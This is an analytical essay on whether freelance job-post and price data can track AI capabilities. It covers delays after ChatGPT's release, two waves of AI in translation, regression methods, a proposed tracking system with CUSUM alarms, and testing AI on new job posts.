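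Safety filters also force testers to decide what to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others included refusals and answers from the substitute model. The first approach is better for studying capability, but the second is closer to what a freelance client would experience, and so to what market data would reflect.

Benchmarks can measure a model before anyone can buy it. Artificial Analysis, for example, tested Fable 5 before its launch. Freelance demand can't respond to a model that clients don't have. If a government cuts off access to a model, demand for freelancers might recover even though AI is as capable as before. Early testing still depends on the developer's cooperation. Outsiders couldn't evaluate Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

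Benchmarks can also measure dangerous capabilities, which labor market data can't. Anthropic tests whether its models can find known security flaws in software, and Mythos 5.2, a version for approved users, found 89.6% of them, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. In an earlier safety report, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all its cybersecurity tests. Demand for freelancers to check clients' security wouldn't show whether AI could carry out a serious attack. Fable 5.2 also sends many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models, so ordinary clients wouldn't see everything the underlying system can do.

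## Do freelance markets move early or late?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it until March 14, 2023. In those seven months, clients' job posts couldn't reflect what GPT-4 could do. AI companies still have stronger models than the ones they have released, so freelance demand can't be a leading indicator of capability itself. But it could change before benchmarks cover the task, before other people adopt AI, or before companies employ fewer people.

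### From a trained model to a missing job post

A new capability reaches the freelance market in stages. A company trains a model and then releases it. Clients hear what it can do, somebody builds the model into a convenient tool, and clients come to trust the results. Clients post fewer jobs only after all of this has happened.

Clients can take years to notice a new AI capability. By early 2021, start-ups were selling copywriting tools built on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Yet Liu and colleagues, whose data start in September 2021, found no sign that exposed work was falling behind other work before ChatGPT came out. Either GPT-3 wrote too badly or too few clients had heard of it. ChatGPT wrote better and became famous almost at once, with 100 million monthly users, according to Qiao and colleagues. A study that measures the delay from ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 therefore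 leaves out part of it.

The tool stage matters more for recent AI. The systems that did best on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026 had professional software and a second agent to criticize their work. A client using the same model through only a chat window has neither.

Clients probably trust AI with low-budget jobs first. Liu and colleagues' estimates imply that posts fell by about 26% in exposed submarkets with low budgets and 17% in those with high budgets, relative to unexposed work. We would expect this pattern if clients tried AI where a failure would lose them little money, but the difference could be due to chance.

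Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT in April 2023 gives some idea of how much programmers relied on it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers got about as much done, though simple tasks such as debugging took them slightly longer, and less experienced programmers produced more and better code. This is weak evidence from a single month, but it suggests that few programmers depended on ChatGPT four months after its release. That is another reason to doubt that it had already replaced a fifth of freelance software jobs.

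### How soon after ChatGPT did demand move?

The earliest dated change is in translation. Qiao and colleagues estimated that translators were already getting about 7% fewer jobs in January 2023, ChatGPT's second month. They left out November and December 2022, so the decline could have started earlier.

Liu and colleagues found that the effect grew over the nine months to August 2023. It would have faded if clients had tried ChatGPT as a novelty and then gone back to hiring people.

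Their other estimate, an immediate drop of about 10% followed by further monthly declines, does not date the drop precisely, because the model allows the trend to break only at ChatGPT's release. If posts had held steady in December and dropped suddenly in January, the model would still have attributed part of the drop to December.

Hui and colleagues detected a fall in work for writers and editors within five months of ChatGPT's release, using data that ended in April 2023. Siddiq and Zhang used quarterly data, which are too coarse to show when the effect began. ChatGPT was available for only one month of the fourth quarter of 2022, so a 6% fall in December would appear as a fall of about 2% for the quarter. Their data do show that the effect was still growing in early 2026.

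Demand for the most exposed work therefore seems to have started falling within about two months and kept falling for more than three years. The Decoder also reported "no signs of recovery" in graphic design and 3D modeling, but the data behind that article ended in July 2023, too early to say much about a recovery.

These dates come from averages over many categories or thousands of freelancers. Someone watching a single type of work would have to wait longer. In a category with 700 posts a month, chance alone moves the count by about 4%, so a fall has to reach roughly 8% before it stands out. If demand drops by two percentage points a month, that takes four months. In a submarket with 20 posts a month, where chance moves the count by about 22%, the same decline would take almost two years to stand out.

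Liu and colleagues believe the effect grew because people were slow to adopt ChatGPT, but they had no data on who used it, so the arrival of GPT-4 could be the reason instead.

### AI hit translation twice

Translation is the best place to study the delay, because two different kinds of AI reached the same market six years apart.

In September 2016 Google described a translation system based on neural networks, which learn from examples of translated text. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reported that the new system made about 60% fewer errors than Google's previous one on several popular language pairs. Google then switched Google Translate to the new system a few languages at a time.

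Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal used this gradual rollout to measure the effect on human translators in a large online labor market. They compared language pairs that Google had switched with pairs it had not yet switched. A general slump in translation would reduce demand for both, so it would not look like an effect of AI. This is a better comparison than one between translators and construction designers.

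They also separated regular translation from transcreation, which means adapting a text to another culture, such as an advertising slogan that depends on a pun. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, a 2023 version of the study found that regular translation jobs fell by 13% to 20%, while transcreation was unaffected. Translators earned less, but the price of a job hardly changed. An early abstract, *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, locates the drop in the languages that Google's new system covered. A later working paper, *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, found the drop both in the market as a whole and among individual translators.

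The data for this first shock end in 2017, so regular translation fell within about 15 months of Google's announcement. The benchmark came first in this case, because Google published its error rates before clients could have reacted to the new system and long before anyone had measured the drop in jobs.

ChatGPT was the second shock. The working paper used questions and answers on the Stack Exchange forums to study its effects, but these are indirect evidence about paid work. The journal version, *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, uses transactions from the labor market in 2022 and 2023. It finds that ChatGPT reduced demand for both regular translation and transcreation, by substantially more than Google's system had reduced demand for regular translation.

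The fall in transcreation is easy to explain. Google's 2016 system translated sentences and could not be asked for a funnier slogan, whereas ChatGPT could write several. Demand held up while AI couldn't do the work and fell after it could, as a good indicator of capability should. ("No detectable effect" in 2016 and 2017 doesn't mean exactly zero, though, and a small fall would have been hard to find if transcreation jobs were rare.)

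The fall in demand for regular translation is more puzzling. Free neural translation had been available for years by November 2022, yet ChatGPT reduced demand by more than Google Translate had. Early tests found that ChatGPT was about as good as Google Translate between major European languages and worse for many others.

One explanation is that ChatGPT's fame led clients to try AI translation for the first time. For those clients, the delay between capability and hiring would have been about six years. Another is that ChatGPT was more useful, because a client could ask it to keep a formal tone or use the company's own terms. The technology slump could also have added to the fall. Each explanation implies a different delay, from six years to a few months, and we can't tell which is right from the size of the fall.

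The two effects are also hard to compare. ChatGPT could handle many languages from its first day, so there was no group of language pairs without it to use as a comparison. The study also does not cover 2018 to 2021. If clients were still slowly switching to Google Translate in 2022, that switch would explain some of the decline in demand for translation after ChatGPT's release.

### Does demand move before benchmarks?

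For freelance writing, market evidence came before the most realistic benchmarks. Hui and colleagues' working paper is dated July 31, 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index didn't come out until 2025. Someone who wanted to know in late 2023 whether AI could do paid writing would have learned more from freelance data than from most benchmarks, which consisted largely of exam questions.

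But a controlled experiment provided evidence sooner than either. In March 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang reported that ChatGPT helped college-educated professionals do short writing tasks faster and better. Unlike the later fall in jobs, their result could not be due to interest rates.

Much of the delay in the freelance market signal came from the time researchers took to publish. Demirci and colleagues first reported the 21% fall in posts in a version of their study dated February 2024, but their data ended in July 2023. Siddiq and Zhang published within three months of their last quarter of data, and a site that counted its own posts could publish within days. Benchmark results can appear even sooner, since developers often release them on the same day as the model.

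The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose almost tenfold between February and November 2026, with the first big jump in July. If freelance demand moves before the benchmark, job posts for the kinds of work in the index should have started falling before July.

In Chin and colleagues' data, video's share of Upwork posts was higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The index covers many other kinds of work, and some of the extra posts may have been for people to make videos with AI. Still, nobody would have predicted the benchmark's rise from that figure.

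It is unclear whether demand has moved since then. Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026 and Chin's in June. The quarterly results from Upwork and Fiverr don't separate 3D modeling, computer-aided design (CAD), video and audio from other work. None of these sources can show whether clients have started replacing freelancers in those fields.

Even weekly counts might show little yet. Suppose a tenth of clients with video jobs now try AI first and it succeeds 41% of the time. Posts would fall by about 4%, which is no more than the usual monthly variation in a category with 700 posts. A flat count at the end of 2026 would therefore be poor evidence against the benchmark. But if posts for this work were still growing as fast as other posts at the end of 2027, we would have to conclude that clients either can't use these systems properly or want something the index doesn't measure.

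### Does demand move before adoption and payrolls?

At most, freelance demand could be a leading indicator of adoption by organizations that are slower to adopt AI than freelance clients. Direct data on use are usually available sooner. For example, ChatGPT's user numbers were public long before the first study of job posts.

AI use can also be detected in finished work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study by Daniotti and coauthors that trained a model to recognize AI-written code and applied it to 80 million contributions to public software projects. The study found that by the end of 2024, AI had helped write about 30% of the functions (small units of code) that US programmers contributed. Freelance posts provide no comparable measure of AI use.

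The case for using freelance data is stronger for predicting ordinary employment. Freelance posts fell by about a fifth within nine months of ChatGPT's release, while effects on employees have been smaller or slower to appear. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report a 13% fall in hiring of people aged 22 to 25 at US companies that adopt AI, and effects of less than 1% in Denmark.

The 13% appears to come from a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% by mid-2025, relative to less exposed occupations. The figure therefore describes a relative fall in the number of young people who had jobs, not in the number hired that year.

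That difference greatly affects timing. Suppose a company employs 1,000 writers and, in a typical month, loses and replaces 20 of them. On the day ChatGPT comes out, it cuts its hiring by a fifth, to 16 a month. If 2% of its writers continue to leave each month, the company will have only 3% fewer writers after eight months and 9% fewer after two and a half years. A freelance client who made the same decision on the same day would post 20% fewer jobs immediately.

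Freelance posts would therefore appear to lead payrolls even if freelance clients and employers reacted to AI at the same time. Such a lead is still useful for forecasting employment, but it doesn't show that freelance clients notice AI's abilities sooner than employers do.

New job advertisements are a fairer comparison with freelance posts, because both measure the start of hiring. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* found that growth in job advertisements slowed within six to nine months at companies exposed to AI agents. The freelance studies of 2023 covered a period of about the same length. The two results concern different AI systems, but they give no reason to think freelance hiring reacts much faster than other hiring.

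Translation allows a comparison of employment and freelance work within one profession. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) describes research that found that translator employment fell in parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes two turning points in translators' labor market data, the first when Google Translate arrived and the second when language models did. Employment and freelance work evidently responded to the same technologies in the same order. To learn which responded first, researchers would have to measure both monthly, for the same languages and around the same release.

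### How to estimate the delay

The freelance studies measure what happened after a release, but none measures how long demand takes to respond to a given improvement in AI. Suppose there are two markets in which every client eventually tries AI before hiring anyone. In one, AI can do 30% of the jobs from the start, but only a third of clients try it in the first quarter and two-thirds in the second. In the other, all clients try it immediately, but it can do only 10% of the jobs at first and improves every quarter.

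| Quarters after release | AI success rate, slow clients | AI success rate, fast clients | Fall in job posts in both markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Job posts are identical in the two markets, although clients respond at once in one and take up to three quarters in the other. To tell the markets apart, we need to know how good AI was at the task in each quarter.

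With that information for many tasks, researchers could use what economists call a distributed lag regression:

change in demand = common change + b₀ × (change in AI success this quarter) + b₁ × (change last quarter) + b₂ × (change two quarters ago) + error

Each task has one such equation per quarter. Demand is the logarithm of the number of posts for the task, and AI success is the share of test jobs that the best available system completes. The common change is whatever affected all tasks in that quarter, such as a general fall in freelance hiring. The equation can include as many past quarters as the data allow.

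Suppose the estimates are b₀ = −0.1, b₁ = −0.3 and b₂ = −0.1. They sum to −0.5, so when AI's success rate rises by 10 percentage points, demand eventually falls by about 5%. A fifth of that fall comes in the same quarter, three-fifths in the next and a fifth in the one after, so the average delay is one quarter.

Researchers can also add the change in AI success in the *next* quarter. If demand tends to fall before measured success rises, freelance data would be a leading indicator of the benchmark. Clients might be reacting to abilities that nobody had tested yet. However, a third factor could be driving both, or AI companies may train their models on the kinds of work most in demand, in which case growing demand would come before better AI.

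### Why one launch date is not enough

If the data cover only one release, the regression can't separate a delayed response from a later event. For example, if writing posts fall sharply in June 2023, clients could be responding to ChatGPT six months late, or companies could have cut their marketing budgets that June. Controlling for the change common to all job types doesn't solve the problem, because a marketing cut reduces demand for writing more than demand for bookkeeping. Adding data from other writing jobs doesn't help either, because June 2023 is six months after the release for all of them.

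A later release for a different task can help show whether the first fall was a delayed response to AI or a result of the marketing cut. If a capable video tool came out in March 2025 and demand for video work fell sharply that September, a six-month delay would explain both falls, while the marketing cut would explain only the first. Two matching delays could still be a coincidence, but ten would be convincing. This method assumes the delay is similar across tasks, which may be wrong if clients can check a video more easily than a translation.

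GPT-4 can't serve as the second release because it followed ChatGPT too closely and improved many of the same tasks. Google's neural translation rollout works better because Google switched languages over at different times. But Google also chose the order. If it began with the most popular languages, and demand for those was already changing differently from demand for the rest, the estimated delay could be wrong.

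Researchers must also date each improvement by when clients could first use it, not by when its score was published. The Remote Labor Index's final score for Claude Fable 5 came out weeks after the model first became available. If demand fell during those weeks, using the score's publication date would make the market appear to have moved before the AI improved.

Noisy benchmark scores cause a different error. The index has so few projects per category that a rise from two successes to four can easily be luck. Demand doesn't respond to lucky scores, so the regression would underestimate how strongly demand responds to real improvements. Combining similar categories would make the scores more reliable but leave fewer categories to compare.

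The index has had only two large rises, in July and November 2026. If clients take two or three quarters to respond, the effects of the November rise won't be fully visible until the second half of 2027, and they would overlap with the effects of the July rise, as the effects of ChatGPT and GPT-4 did.

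## How could evaluators build a tracking system?

To measure how clients respond to better AI, evaluators need regular counts of freelance jobs for each task and regular tests of AI on the same tasks. A public index counted freelance jobs from 2016 to 2024, and other teams have since built several other parts of such a tracking system.

### The Online Labour Index

The Online Labour Index tracked the daily number of new job posts on the largest freelance sites. In *Online Labour Index*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2016) explain how they built it at the Oxford Internet Institute. They listed 40 sites, estimated the traffic to each, and chose the five busiest that they could collect data from. The five sites, which included Upwork, Freelancer.com and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, received about 70% of the traffic.

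A scraper, a program that downloads web pages automatically, regularly saved each site's list of open jobs. Any job that had not appeared before counted as new. The scraper missed jobs that clients posted and filled between two visits, so Kässi and Lehdonvirta published an index, with May 2016 set to 100, instead of a total. The index is accurate only if the share of missed jobs stays constant, which may no longer be a safe assumption. In November 2026 Upwork opened a public test of Upwork Now, which connects clients with freelancers who are online and can start at once. A scraper could easily miss jobs filled that quickly.

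The index sorted work into only six types, and a type like "writing and translation" is far too broad to show which tasks AI can do. The index also moved for reasons unrelated to technology. In spring 2017 it rose by a third, from 105 to 140, and then fell back. Kässi and Lehdonvirta traced the rise to marketing by the sites. Someone who started watching that June would have seen demand for freelancers slump only because the promotion had ended.

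Stephany, Kässi and Lehdonvirta later added three Spanish-language and three Russian-language sites to the index. But data collection stopped in September 2024 "due to access limitations", according to the Online Labour Observatory's *Decoding the Online Labour Index (2016–2024)*, so the index doesn't cover the period when AI improved most. According to the same review, the counts of job posts are reasonably comparable over time, especially from 2021, although changes to the scraper caused some of the fluctuations. The review describes the counts of freelancers as only a proof of concept.

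### Upwork's monthly hiring reports

Upwork launched a monthly hiring report in September 2025, calling the freelance economy "a leading indicator for the broader labor market" (Upwork, 2025). The report compares each month's new US contracts with the previous month's. Contracts are a better measure than posts, but monthly changes are very noisy. In December 2025, for example, demand for e-commerce development was 56% lower than in November but 14% higher than a year earlier (Upwork, 2026).

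Chin and colleagues found that content writing's share of Upwork posts fell by 31% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, an average of about 3% a month. A 15% jump in one month can easily hide a decline that gradual. The first report presented a 15% rise in content writing during August 2025 as a sign that work once thought vulnerable to AI was growing.

Upwork also chooses which skills to mention and doesn't give the number of contracts behind each percentage. In the January report, demand for some operational skills is up by 150% according to a heading, but the largest increase listed under it is 23%. The series may have ended, since none of Upwork's four press releases between June 5 and August 10, 2026 was a hiring report.

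### Which parts already exist?

Researchers have tried most parts of a tracking system separately. For example, *UpBench* (2025) tested AI on real freelance jobs. The table shows this existing work and what a tracking system would have to add.

| Part | Already done | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Counting jobs | Online Labour Index, Upwork's hiring reports | Count paid jobs on several sites |
| Sorting jobs by task | Skill clusters by Liu and colleagues, standardized tasks by Chin and colleagues | Publish fixed definitions and revise them once a year |
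| Measuring prices | Price comparisons by Chin and colleagues | Publish a monthly price index for each type of job |
| Raising alarms | Standard methods from factory quality control | Apply them to freelance demand |
| Testing AI on the jobs | Remote Labor Index, *UpBench* | Use random samples of new posts and compare the results with later demand |

### Getting the data

A partnership with a platform provides the best data. The OpenAI and Upwork team had the full text of job posts and records of hires and hours worked. *WIH report* (Reis, 2024), a feasibility study for European statisticians, also concludes that formal agreements are the best approach, but most platforms didn't respond to the first requests.

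A platform can also end a partnership if the results embarrass it. The contract should therefore set the publication dates, give the platform no veto over results, require several months' notice of withdrawal, and let the evaluators keep the totals they have already calculated.

Evaluators can collect public pages without an agreement, but sites can block them. The study that Reis describes found that some sites let a scraper open a great many pages, while others blocked it immediately. Many sites also forbid scraping in their terms of use, and the law differs between countries, so evaluators would need legal advice before starting.

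Outsiders can still count posts, as the company Vollna did on Upwork. The site that Qiao and colleagues studied also publicly displayed each freelancer's past jobs, with their titles, dates and prices. *How the Online Labour Index is constructed* (Kässi, 2016) describes a scraper that recorded whether each job was open, in progress or completed. Evaluators could use that status to count the jobs that clients filled.

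Payment records like Ramp's don't identify the type of work, so they are useful mainly for checking whether clients who post fewer jobs also spend less on freelancers.

Job posts sometimes name the client, and freelancers' profiles describe identifiable people. European data protection law covers such information even when it is public. A tracking system doesn't need names, so it could remove them on collection. It could also publish figures only for types of work with, say, at least 20 posts a month. Chin's team used a language model to classify 36,896 ChatGPT conversations without any researcher reading users' messages. Evaluators could classify job posts in much the same way, though people would have to read a sample to check the model.

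The system must also keep working if evaluators lose access to a site. Suppose one site has a steady 8,000 posts a month and another has a steady 2,000. If the larger site blocks the scraper, the combined total falls by 80% even though neither site has fewer posts. Evaluators should therefore calculate a separate index for each site. In this example, the larger site's index would stay at 100 until its data stopped, and the smaller site's index would stay at 100 throughout.

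### Sorting jobs by task

Liu and colleagues used a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, to group jobs with similar embeddings into submarkets. This works well for discovering types of work but not for tracking them, because the boundaries between groups will shift if evaluators rerun the algorithm on next year's posts. A type of work may then seem to shrink because some of its posts now fall into another group.

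Chin and colleagues instead used the same task definitions for every period. A tracking system could do this with narrower task types, such as "write an English blog post of up to 1,000 words". Each type would need a written rule and some example job posts, which a language model could then use to sort new posts.

Small changes in the model's accuracy can distort the count. If the model misses 10% of blog-post jobs one year and 20% the next, the count falls by 11% even though demand hasn't changed. Evaluators should therefore keep a set of human-labeled posts, test every new version of the model on it, and re-sort all the old posts with the new version.

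The definitions should describe what the client wants delivered, not how the freelancer should produce it. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, told analysts that clients increasingly assume freelancers will use AI and don't say so in the post, according to PYMNTS. The number of posts that mention AI could therefore fall even as freelancers use AI more.

A task can also change while its name stays the same. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) deals with this problem in ordinary US job advertisements by scoring the text of each one for AI exposure, instead of giving every job in an occupation the same score. This separates changes in which jobs employers advertise from changes in the tasks within similar jobs. For example, suppose clients post 500 blog-writing jobs a month, and the share who only want someone to correct an AI draft rises from 5% to 40%. The total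 is still 500, but jobs that involve writing the post have dropped 37%, from 475 to 300.

New kinds of work may be less of a problem than they seem, because a fixed list of tasks can describe most new jobs as new combinations. Chin and colleagues looked at pairs of tasks in AI-related posts that clients had seldom or never requested together before generative AI. In 98.6% of these pairs, each task had appeared in at least 200 earlier posts. This is partly because the tasks are broad. For example, "create and produce videos" covers almost any new way of making a video. Evaluators should put posts that fit no type into a separate group, review the group regularly, and add new types once a year.

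### Measuring demand

The system should count jobs that lead to a payment where possible, because AI has made posts so easy to write. It should compare each type of work with a basket of other types. For example, Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that entry-level posts on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, while all posts fell by 19.1%. The relative fall is 1 − 0.707/0.809, or about 13%. The calculation would be the same for a task, although "entry-level" is not one.

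Choosing the basket is hard because AI may soon affect any type of work that clients buy online. Exposure scores can help if researchers keep them up to date. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes an index by Dominski and Lee that scores occupations' exposure to five stages of AI, from narrow machine learning to agents, and links the scores to a US employment survey.

Direct tests would be a better way to choose the basket than scores. The basket could consist of types of work in which the best available AI still fails nearly all of a sample of jobs. Once AI starts to succeed at one of these types, evaluators would replace it at the next annual revision. They would calculate results for both the old and new baskets for a few months so that the change doesn't cause a jump in the results. They should also publish results for several baskets, because the choice of comparison group changed the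 conclusions of several earlier studies.

### Measuring prices

A fixed-basket index is the cost of buying the same set of jobs at each month's prices. In the earlier example where AI replaced freelancers on half of the simple jobs and halved the price of the rest, the average price rose by 21%. But at the new prices, the original 60 simple and 40 complex jobs would cost 60 × $25 + 40 × $300 = $13,500 instead of $15,000, so the fixed-basket index fell by 10%.

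This requires prices for the same job in different months, and few freelance jobs are identical. A hedonic regression gets around the problem by estimating how much each feature of a job adds to its price:

ln(price) = b₁ × (feature 1) + b₂ × (feature 2) + … + month effect + error

For translation, the features might be the number of words, the languages, the subject and the deadline. The month effect is the part of the price level that these features don't explain. If it is 0 in January and −0.105 in July, a job with the same features costs about 10% less in July, since e^−0.105 ≈ 0.90.

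Chin and colleagues ran a regression of this form, but they used it to compare AI-related jobs with other jobs, not to follow prices over time. Accounting for the month and type of work reduced the gap in fixed-price budgets from about 70% to 52%. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects bigger projects, so a price index would also need measures of job size.

Hours worked should not be one of those features. If AI halves the time a translation takes and the price also halves, a regression that controls for hours will show no change in price, which hides the effect we want to measure. Word count is safer because it describes what the client receives.

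Each type of work also needs its own regression. If we put the simple and complex jobs from the example into one regression, with job type as the only feature, the month effect implies that prices fell by 29%. In fact the price of simple jobs fell by 50% and the price of complex jobs didn't change.

### When should the system raise an alarm?

If a type of work gets 100 posts a month, the count varies by about 10% by chance, so evaluators can't distinguish a real 10% fall from chance in a single month. Actual counts vary even more, because demand is seasonal and some clients post many jobs at once.

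Watching many types also produces false alarms. If evaluators test 200 types every month at the usual 5% significance level, they will get about ten false alarms a month even when nothing has changed. If demand has really fallen for ten types and the test detects eight of them, it will also flag about 5% of the other 190, so more than half of the alarms will be false.

A much stricter test would remove most false alarms, but also most real alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a month below 5%, evaluators would have to ignore falls of less than about 35% in a job type with 100 posts.

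Combining evidence from several months is better. Change-point detection methods do this to find when a series moved to a new level. One of the simplest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which factories use to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. Every month, we take the shortfall from the expected number of posts, subtract a small allowance for chance, and add the result to a running total. If the total would drop below zero, we reset it to zero. The system raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

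Here is an example with 100 expected posts, an allowance of 5 and a threshold of 50:

| Month | Posts | Shortfall minus 5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 88 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 84 | 11 | 18 |
| 4 | 86 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 82 | 13 | 40 |
| 6 | 83 | 12 | 52 (alarm) |

No month is more than two standard deviations below 100, but five low months in a row are enough to trigger the alarm.

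With these settings, a single type of work would produce a false alarm about once every 930 months, so 200 types would produce one roughly every five months. A lasting 10% fall would trigger an alarm after about ten months on average, and a 20% fall after about four. Lowering the threshold to 40 would shorten the wait for a 10% fall to about eight months, but false alarms would occur about every seven weeks.

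Having more posts would help much more than lowering the threshold. With 400 posts a month, chance variation is only 5%, and a system with its settings rescaled to match would detect a 10% fall in about four months. Upwork says clients post more than a million US jobs a year on its site. If these were spread evenly over 200 job types, each type would get about 400 posts a month, but in practice a few types would have thousands and many would have far fewer than 400.

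These figures assume that the true expected number is 100. If it is 97.5, the average time to a false alarm drops from 930 months to about 140. An expected value based on one year of data could easily be wrong by that much, so evaluators should use several years where they can. If dozens of alarms sound in the same month, they should suspect a change to the site or the comparison basket, because a sudden advance in dozens of unrelated tasks is less likely.

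### Testing AI on new job posts

An alarm means only that demand has fallen. To find out whether AI can do the work, evaluators could give a random sample of recently posted jobs to the best publicly available AI systems and have people grade the results.

*UpBench* comes closest to this, but it contains only simple, well-defined jobs, so we couldn't infer from a high score how well AI does on a typical job post.

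The graders shouldn't know which work came from AI, so they also need to see human work on the same jobs. A platform partner could ask clients and freelancers for permission to use the finished work. Otherwise, evaluators would have to hire freelancers, which at $100 per job would cost $100,000 for a round of 50 jobs in each of 20 types. If three people graded each AI attempt and took as long as graders on the Remote Labor Index, grading one system would take 570 hours. An automated judge would be cheaper, but the one built for the Remote Labor Index scored new models far too highly. I would rather test fewer types of work than rely on an automated judge.

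Clients could do some of the grading. After a job ended, evaluators could pay the client to compare the freelancer's work with an AI's, without saying which was which. The comparison wouldn't be fully blind, because the client would often recognize the freelancer's work, but it would use the client's own standard, which is the one that matters for demand.

New posts are a biased sample because they exclude the jobs that clients already give to AI. Suppose clients used to post 100 jobs a month, and AI can now do 60 of them. If clients stop posting 50 of those 60, AI can do only 10 of the 50 jobs still on the site. It then scores 20% on new posts, even though it can do 60% of the original jobs. Evaluators therefore also need to test AI on a fixed sample of old posts to measure its progress on the original mix of jobs. Scores on new posts measure how much of the remaining demand AI could take.

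With 50 jobs per type, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so evaluators could detect big improvements but not small ones.

### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Evaluators could always find some AI product that might explain a fall in demand, so they should publish their definition of a correct alarm before the data arrive. For example, an alarm might count as correct if AI passes at least half of the old test jobs of that type within three months and its score is at least 20 points higher than a year before.

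Evaluators also need to test types of work that didn't trigger an alarm. If 18 out of 30 alarms are hits, but 15 out of 30 randomly chosen types without an alarm would meet the same standard, the alarms add very little.

Evaluators could also use the test results to predict demand. They could record AI's success rate on each type of work now, predict that demand will fall most where the rate has risen most, and check a year later. To be distinguishable from chance, the correlation between the rise in success rate and the fall in demand would have to be about 0.44 with 20 types of work, or about 0.28 with 50. Evaluators could add the same success rates to the regression that estimates how long clients take to respond.

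Before relying on the alarms, evaluators should test them on data from 2022 and 2023. The Gig Economy Data Hub's *Online Labour Index* page links to an open archive of the index. Evaluators could set the thresholds using only data from before 2022, then run the alarms on the next two years one month at a time, without using later data. A good system would raise an alarm for writing in 2023, but would not raise one when interest rates rose in 2022 or when the sites' marketing campaigns ended in 2017.

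Passing this test would be only modest evidence that the system works. The index combines writing with translation, so evaluators can't use it to test narrow types of work. They also know when ChatGPT came out and which work declined, so they may unintentionally choose settings that fit those facts. They would get stronger evidence by publishing their rules first and then testing them on future releases.

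### When AI agents use the platforms

Both freelancers and clients can use the connection for AI agents that Upwork (2026) opened in August. Freelancers' agents can look for jobs, write proposals and submit finished work. The agents act through the accounts of people whose identity Upwork can check, so they aren't independent sellers. Upwork said it had already noticed agents trying to log in for their users.

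These agents could distort nearly every count. A client's agent might split a $500 website into five $100 jobs, so that posts rise fivefold and the average price falls by 80%, although the client still pays $500 for one website. Bids, already a poor measure of demand, will become even less informative.

The hardest case to detect is a freelancer whose AI agent does the whole job. The platform records a normal sale by a person, so demand looks steady. Evaluators could discover this only by testing AI on the same jobs.

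Upwork can identify the jobs that start through its new connection, and evaluators should ask for data on them as a separate series. The company says spending on these jobs grew by more than 150% from September to October 2026, but it gave no dollar amount. An increase from $100,000 to just over $250,000 would fit that description but hardly affect a site that handles over $900 million a quarter.

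Some work may also move to sites where clients hire AI directly. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* notes that several such sites appeared in early 2026. Sales on these sites could be better evidence than a fall in job posts, because each sale would mean a client had paid for AI's work. Evaluators would still have to check that the client accepted the work and that no person had secretly done it.

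### Shrinking platforms and fake jobs

As a platform shrinks and its data become noisier, evaluators can combine similar types of work or use quarterly counts. When too few posts remain, they should mark that type of work as no longer measurable, because readers could mistake a flat line near zero for a sign that AI has stopped improving.

If investors or governments start to act on the results, some people will have a reason to manipulate them. Posting a fake job costs almost nothing, and 100 fake posts would hide a 50% fall in a job type that normally gets 200 posts a month. Paid jobs are only slightly harder to fake. Someone with both a client and a freelancer account could pay themselves for 100 jobs at $50 each and get most of the money back. Upwork's client fee would be at most $500, plus whatever it charged the freelancer. Evaluators could reduce the risk by limiting how much any one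 client can affect the count and by checking whether the same change appears on other sites.

AI companies could also train their models on the test jobs, so evaluators should keep the finished work and grading notes private and draw new jobs for every round.

### What could people do with the results?

The sensible response depends on both the demand data and the tests:

| | AI passes most test jobs | AI fails most test jobs |
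|---|---|---|
| Demand has fallen | Warn freelancers and training providers, and check for similar changes in ordinary hiring | Look for other causes, including clients who overrate AI |
| Demand is steady | Find out whether cost, trust or lack of awareness is holding clients back | Keep monitoring |

An alarm alone is enough to justify low-stakes decisions, such as which tasks to test next or which benchmark to fund. That would be useful because existing benchmarks cover so few of the tasks in the economy. A government should wait for the test results and for evidence from ordinary employers before it spends money on retraining translators. The system wouldn't help anyone decide whether a new model is safe to release, because clients can't respond to a model before they have it.
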